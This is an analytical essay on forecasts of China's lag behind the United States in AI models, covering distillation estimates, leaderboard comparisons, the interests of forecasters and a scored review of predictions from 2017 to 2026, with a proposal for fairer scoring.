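On November 26, 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported an internal estimate that researchers at DeepSeek had made in October. They thought that their lag could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if they completely lost access to distillation. The estimate was widely reported, and the next day Tom's Hardware published Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, under a headline that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

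The nine-month figure is therefore a conditional forecast by unnamed employees of one company, not a measurement of the gap in November. It implies that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. The forecast is valuable evidence because these researchers know far more than outsiders about how they train their models, but The News International reports no calculation behind it. It also covers only the loss of distillation, and losing rented chips as well could make the lag longer.

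### Trump's claim of a lead "by a lot"

President Trump said several times in January 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". The fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated the claim Half True in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026). It found that the United States had a large lead in chips but a lead of only a few months in models, and that China had advantages in electricity and the supply of talent.

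| Source | Estimate of China's lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Three to six months | June 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" | September 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Six months | January 2026 |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | Six to 18 months to match a new American model | January 2026 |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Sheehan described how long a Chinese company takes to match the best new American model, which is a forward-looking lag. Hassabis said Chinese models were six months behind, which sounds more like a backward-looking lag. Huang's remark was a figure of speech. Of the four estimates, only Sheehan's range extends beyond six months, and only his comes from someone outside government and the AI industry.

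PolitiFact's rating is reasonable for AI as a whole, but Trump named no measure, so his claim can't be tested precisely. A sevenfold lead in computing power is large. A six-month lead matters little to a company choosing a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal if AI soon does most AI research.

### Institutional interest

Almost every organization that assesses the gap has something to gain from the answer. The National Security Commission on AI included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and it recommended much more government spending on AI. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. JPMorganChase wrote its assessment for corporate clients, and Recorded Future sells intelligence about security threats.

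These interests don't reliably predict how large a gap someone will report. Sacks cited a short Chinese lag to argue that overly strict export controls could backfire. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap but draws the opposite conclusion about controls.

A claim from a party with an interest in it needs checking, but it may still be true. Outsiders can test claims about a published model, as Epoch AI did when its results supported Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3. They can't test DeepSeek's estimate of the value of distillation, because it depends on training records that only DeepSeek has.

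## How past predictions have fared

Since at least 2017, people have predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI, fall further behind, or catch up by a particular date. Many of the best-known predictions were wrong. Some overestimated China's progress and others underestimated it.

A forecast needs a deadline, a measure that outsiders can check, and a record of the forecaster's own words. If any of these is missing, the forecast can't be scored, even if later events make it look foolish. Some famous statements estimated the lag at the time instead of forecasting it, and later measurements can test those too.

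### From 2017 to 2024

China's 2017 plan mixes vague goals with precise ones. In DigiChina's translation, the plan called for AI in China to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. This goal can't be scored because the plan gives no measure for it. The plan also called for "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading by 2025, a goal that one strong product could meet.

The plan's financial targets are easier to score. The target for 2025 was a core AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister put the actual figure at three times that, so China met the target by official figures. The target for 2020 was 150 billion yuan. China probably met that one too, because otherwise the industry would have had to grow by more than 50 percent a year to reach 1.2 trillion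 yuan in 2025. But the government both set the targets and counts the results, and it could have broadened its definition of the core industry after setting them.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, divided AI into four waves and estimated the two countries' shares of capability in each. He expected China's share to rise within five years from 60 to 80 percent in perception (which includes face recognition), from 50 to 60 percent in internet services, from 10 to 50 percent in autonomous machines, and from 10 to 30 percent in business software. The forecasts came due in 2023, but they can't be scored because the shares have no unit of measurement.

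Lee's reasoning is easier to judge. He thought that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's data and entrepreneurs would matter most. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which doesn't fit neatly into any of his four waves. In May 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 300 Arena points. Lee had acknowledged that a new breakthrough at a single company could upset his forecast.

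In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that "it is already over in my opinion." He didn't specify how to measure the outcome, and his deadline is 2036 at the earliest. If he meant that China had already won in AI models, he was wrong, since Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American. But much of his complaint was about how slowly the Pentagon adopted new technology, and the United States could lead in models and still have that problem.

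*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, overestimated the gap. The three reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by December 2024 DeepSeek had V3, which it rated comparable to the newer GPT-4o. Chinese developers therefore probably needed less than 21 months to match GPT-4. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months.

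Their main argument was that regulating American AI would not give China the lead. That forecast is still untested, because the US government put few limits on frontier developers over the following three years. A test may now be starting. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos as a de facto licensing system for frontier models.

Estimates of two years or more were still common in 2024. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in April that China was possibly two years behind. In May, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and DeepSeek's V3 matched it about seven months later, by DeepSeek's own rating. Even if that rating understated the gap by several months, both estimates were far too long. By December, Schmidt was saying that China had caught up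 remarkably in the previous six months. Tsai's estimate was wrong even though he had no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress, so a sincere statement against the speaker's interest isn't necessarily accurate.

### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 led some people to expect the gap to vanish and others to expect it to widen. Amodei thought few companies would keep up once spending on reasoning models grew. He also thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the United States could then take a commanding lead if China lacked millions of chips. It is too early to judge that forecast, and the condition about chips may not be met.

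So far, neither expectation has come true. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro, but Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024. Open-weight models were therefore about as close to the frontier before R1 as in November 2026, although the closest one had changed from American to Chinese.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumed that in mid-2026 the best Chinese developer would be about six months behind and China would hold about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Both figures were close. Most measured lags that summer were between three and seven months. China's share of computing power at the end of 2025 was about 9 percent, or 14 percent if chips rented abroad count.

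The scenario did worse on what the Chinese government would do. In the scenario, Beijing brings the leading laboratories together in one national project in 2026, but Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were still releasing competing models that autumn. The scenario also has Chinese spies stealing an American model's weights in early 2027, which is still pending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario to make one possible future concrete, so it would be unfair to count each detail as a separate forecast.

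### Did a Chinese model top a major leaderboard?

The State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions and grades them the following year. In October 2025, it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now Arena) or Artificial Analysis. In its summary of the report, Air Street Press (2025) shortened this to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

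A year later, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages. It noted that Kimi K3 led on this one task, not overall.

That grade is too generous by the publisher's own standard. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the grading, requires a win on a broad measure of capability that survives routine updates, and it rules out a "narrow subtask win". K3 had only just entered the overall top ten when it led the web board, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's weekly rankings. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, called the frontier a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prediction was therefore correct only on its loosest wording.

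In the week of November 16–22, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the overall board with 1,527 points. The best Chinese model, K3, was 22nd with 1,488. The gap between the two countries' best models was also 39 points in March. K3.1 Pro was seven places below K3, although it scores higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis' tests, so a forecaster predicting results on "a major leaderboard" would have had to specify which one.

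### The forecast for December 3, 2026

About six months before the date in its title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, gave the forecast a date and a measure but presented it partly as a joke.

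Dborin's prediction was wrong. On December 3, Raschka put K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Dborin had used the Intelligence Index, where K3.1 Pro was also behind, by 11 to 12 points according to EconoTimes. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, that week, but it was 175 days behind.

The forecast had looked much better in October, when Willison reported that K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a month later, Dborin might have seemed nearly right. How good a forecast for a single day looks can depend on when one model is released.

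Dborin had also warned readers against relying on one index. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. A forecast based on the flat average would have been off by about two months on December 3, compared with three months for the headline forecast.

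A straight line was a poor model of the gap in any case. It would have crossed zero in 2027, putting open-weight models ahead of closed ones. Developers who learn partly from the leader's releases will find the last few months of the gap harder to close, because they can't learn from a model that hasn't been released yet.

### Forecasts still pending

The most precise pending forecast concerns when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview. In July, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 161 and extended the trend in Chinese models' scores to that level.

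| Forecast | Due | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models match Mythos Preview (scaling01) | December 28, 2026–June 18, 2027 | ECI score of 161 |
| Moonshot matches it (scaling01) | November 7, 2026–February 22, 2027 | ECI score of 161 |
| Z.ai matches it (scaling01) | October 24, 2026–April 21, 2027 | ECI score of 161 |
| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic (scaling01) | February 2027 | Intelligence Index |
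| China has a model on par with Mythos (Tang Jie) | End of 2026 | None given |
| China doesn't sustainably surpass the United States (Recorded Future) | 2030 | Six pillars of national strength |
| China is the world's primary AI innovation center (2017 plan) | 2030 | None given |

The date ranges from scaling01 describe uncertainty about the trend lines, but a single model can score well above or below its line, so the ranges are too narrow as forecasts of when the first Chinese model will reach 161 on the ECI. K3.1 Pro came out before Moonshot's range began. If it scores 161 or more, the forecasts for Moonshot and for China as a whole put the date too late.

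ChinaTalk reports that Tang, a founder of Z.ai, made his forecast to Elon Musk on X in June. He gave a deadline but did not specify a measure, so people will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 already rivaled Mythos at hacking by September, but that does not mean it was as good overall.

### Common mistakes

Forecasters have overrated both countries.

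| Statement | Score | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan's industry target for 2025 | Hit on official figures | Underestimated the industry's growth |
| Lee, 2018 | Unscorable | Overrated China's advantage in data |
| Chaillan, 2021 | Unscorable | Overrated China, if he meant models |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding's reported lag, 2023 | Too long | Overrated the American lead |
| Tsai and Schmidt, 2024 | Too long | Overrated the American lead |
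| *AI 2027* on the lag and computing power | Close | – |
| *AI 2027* on a national project in 2026 | Miss so far | Overrated central control in China |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | Miss on overall boards | Overrated Chinese models |
| Dborin, 2026 | Miss | Overrated open-weight models |

Governments have apparently made such errors too. In June 2026, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that China had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. The agencies' forecasts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how large the error was. News reports can also exaggerate how much has changed. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China went from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye", but gives no source or measure for the five-year figure.

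One recurring mistake is to treat an input as a result. Lee inferred future leadership from data and entrepreneurs. Anyone who expected a lag of many years from the sevenfold American lead in computing power would have made the same mistake, since a lead that large corresponds to a lag of only about nine months.

Another mistake is to draw a conclusion from one surprising release. After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Two months later, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index. 佘 recalls that some people went to the other extreme during the quiet months after K3, deciding that Chinese progress had depended on distillation and that stronger American defenses had ended it, but K3.1 Pro came out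 after those defenses were in place.

In July, scaling01 expected talk of catching up to end once GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 were public. Instead, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released. Such mistakes are easy to make because people write most about the gap just after a major launch, when a new Chinese model has made the lag unusually short.

People also tend to assume that export controls work immediately or not at all. Senators Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek an export control failure in early 2025, although the company had bought the chips for V3 before the rules covered them. The chip shortage was easier to see by the summer of 2026, when Moonshot had to turn away new users. A useful forecast about controls would include when they should start to affect new models and by how much.

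### What a fair record would need

These cases can't show how often predictions are wrong, because people remember dramatic predictions and forget dull ones that came true. Suppose analysts made 200 forecasts and got 50 wrong, an error rate of 25 percent. If later writers recall half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones, they will count 25 failures and 15 successes, an apparent error rate of about 63 percent.

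The State of AI Report comes closer to a fair record because it publishes its predictions in advance and grades all of them. Since 2018 it has counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent if partial hits count as misses. But it grades its own predictions, and few of them concern the gap between the two countries. In one that did, it predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. That was a miss, although something close to it happened a few years later.

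A fair record would include every forecast from a list of sources chosen in advance. Each forecast would name the index and its version, say whether the lag is backward- or forward-looking, and give a probability. Someone other than the forecaster would grade it. The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance to a Chinese model topping Arena's overall board by October 2026 would score 0.49, while someone who gave it 10 percent would score 0.01. Over many forecasts, the average shows whether a forecaster does better than always answering 50 percent, which scores 0.25.

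The record should also include a simple rule to compare forecasters with, such as assuming that the lag won't change. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. A forecast that the lag would still be 95 days on December 3 would have been off by two days. This was partly luck, because K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind a month before that date.
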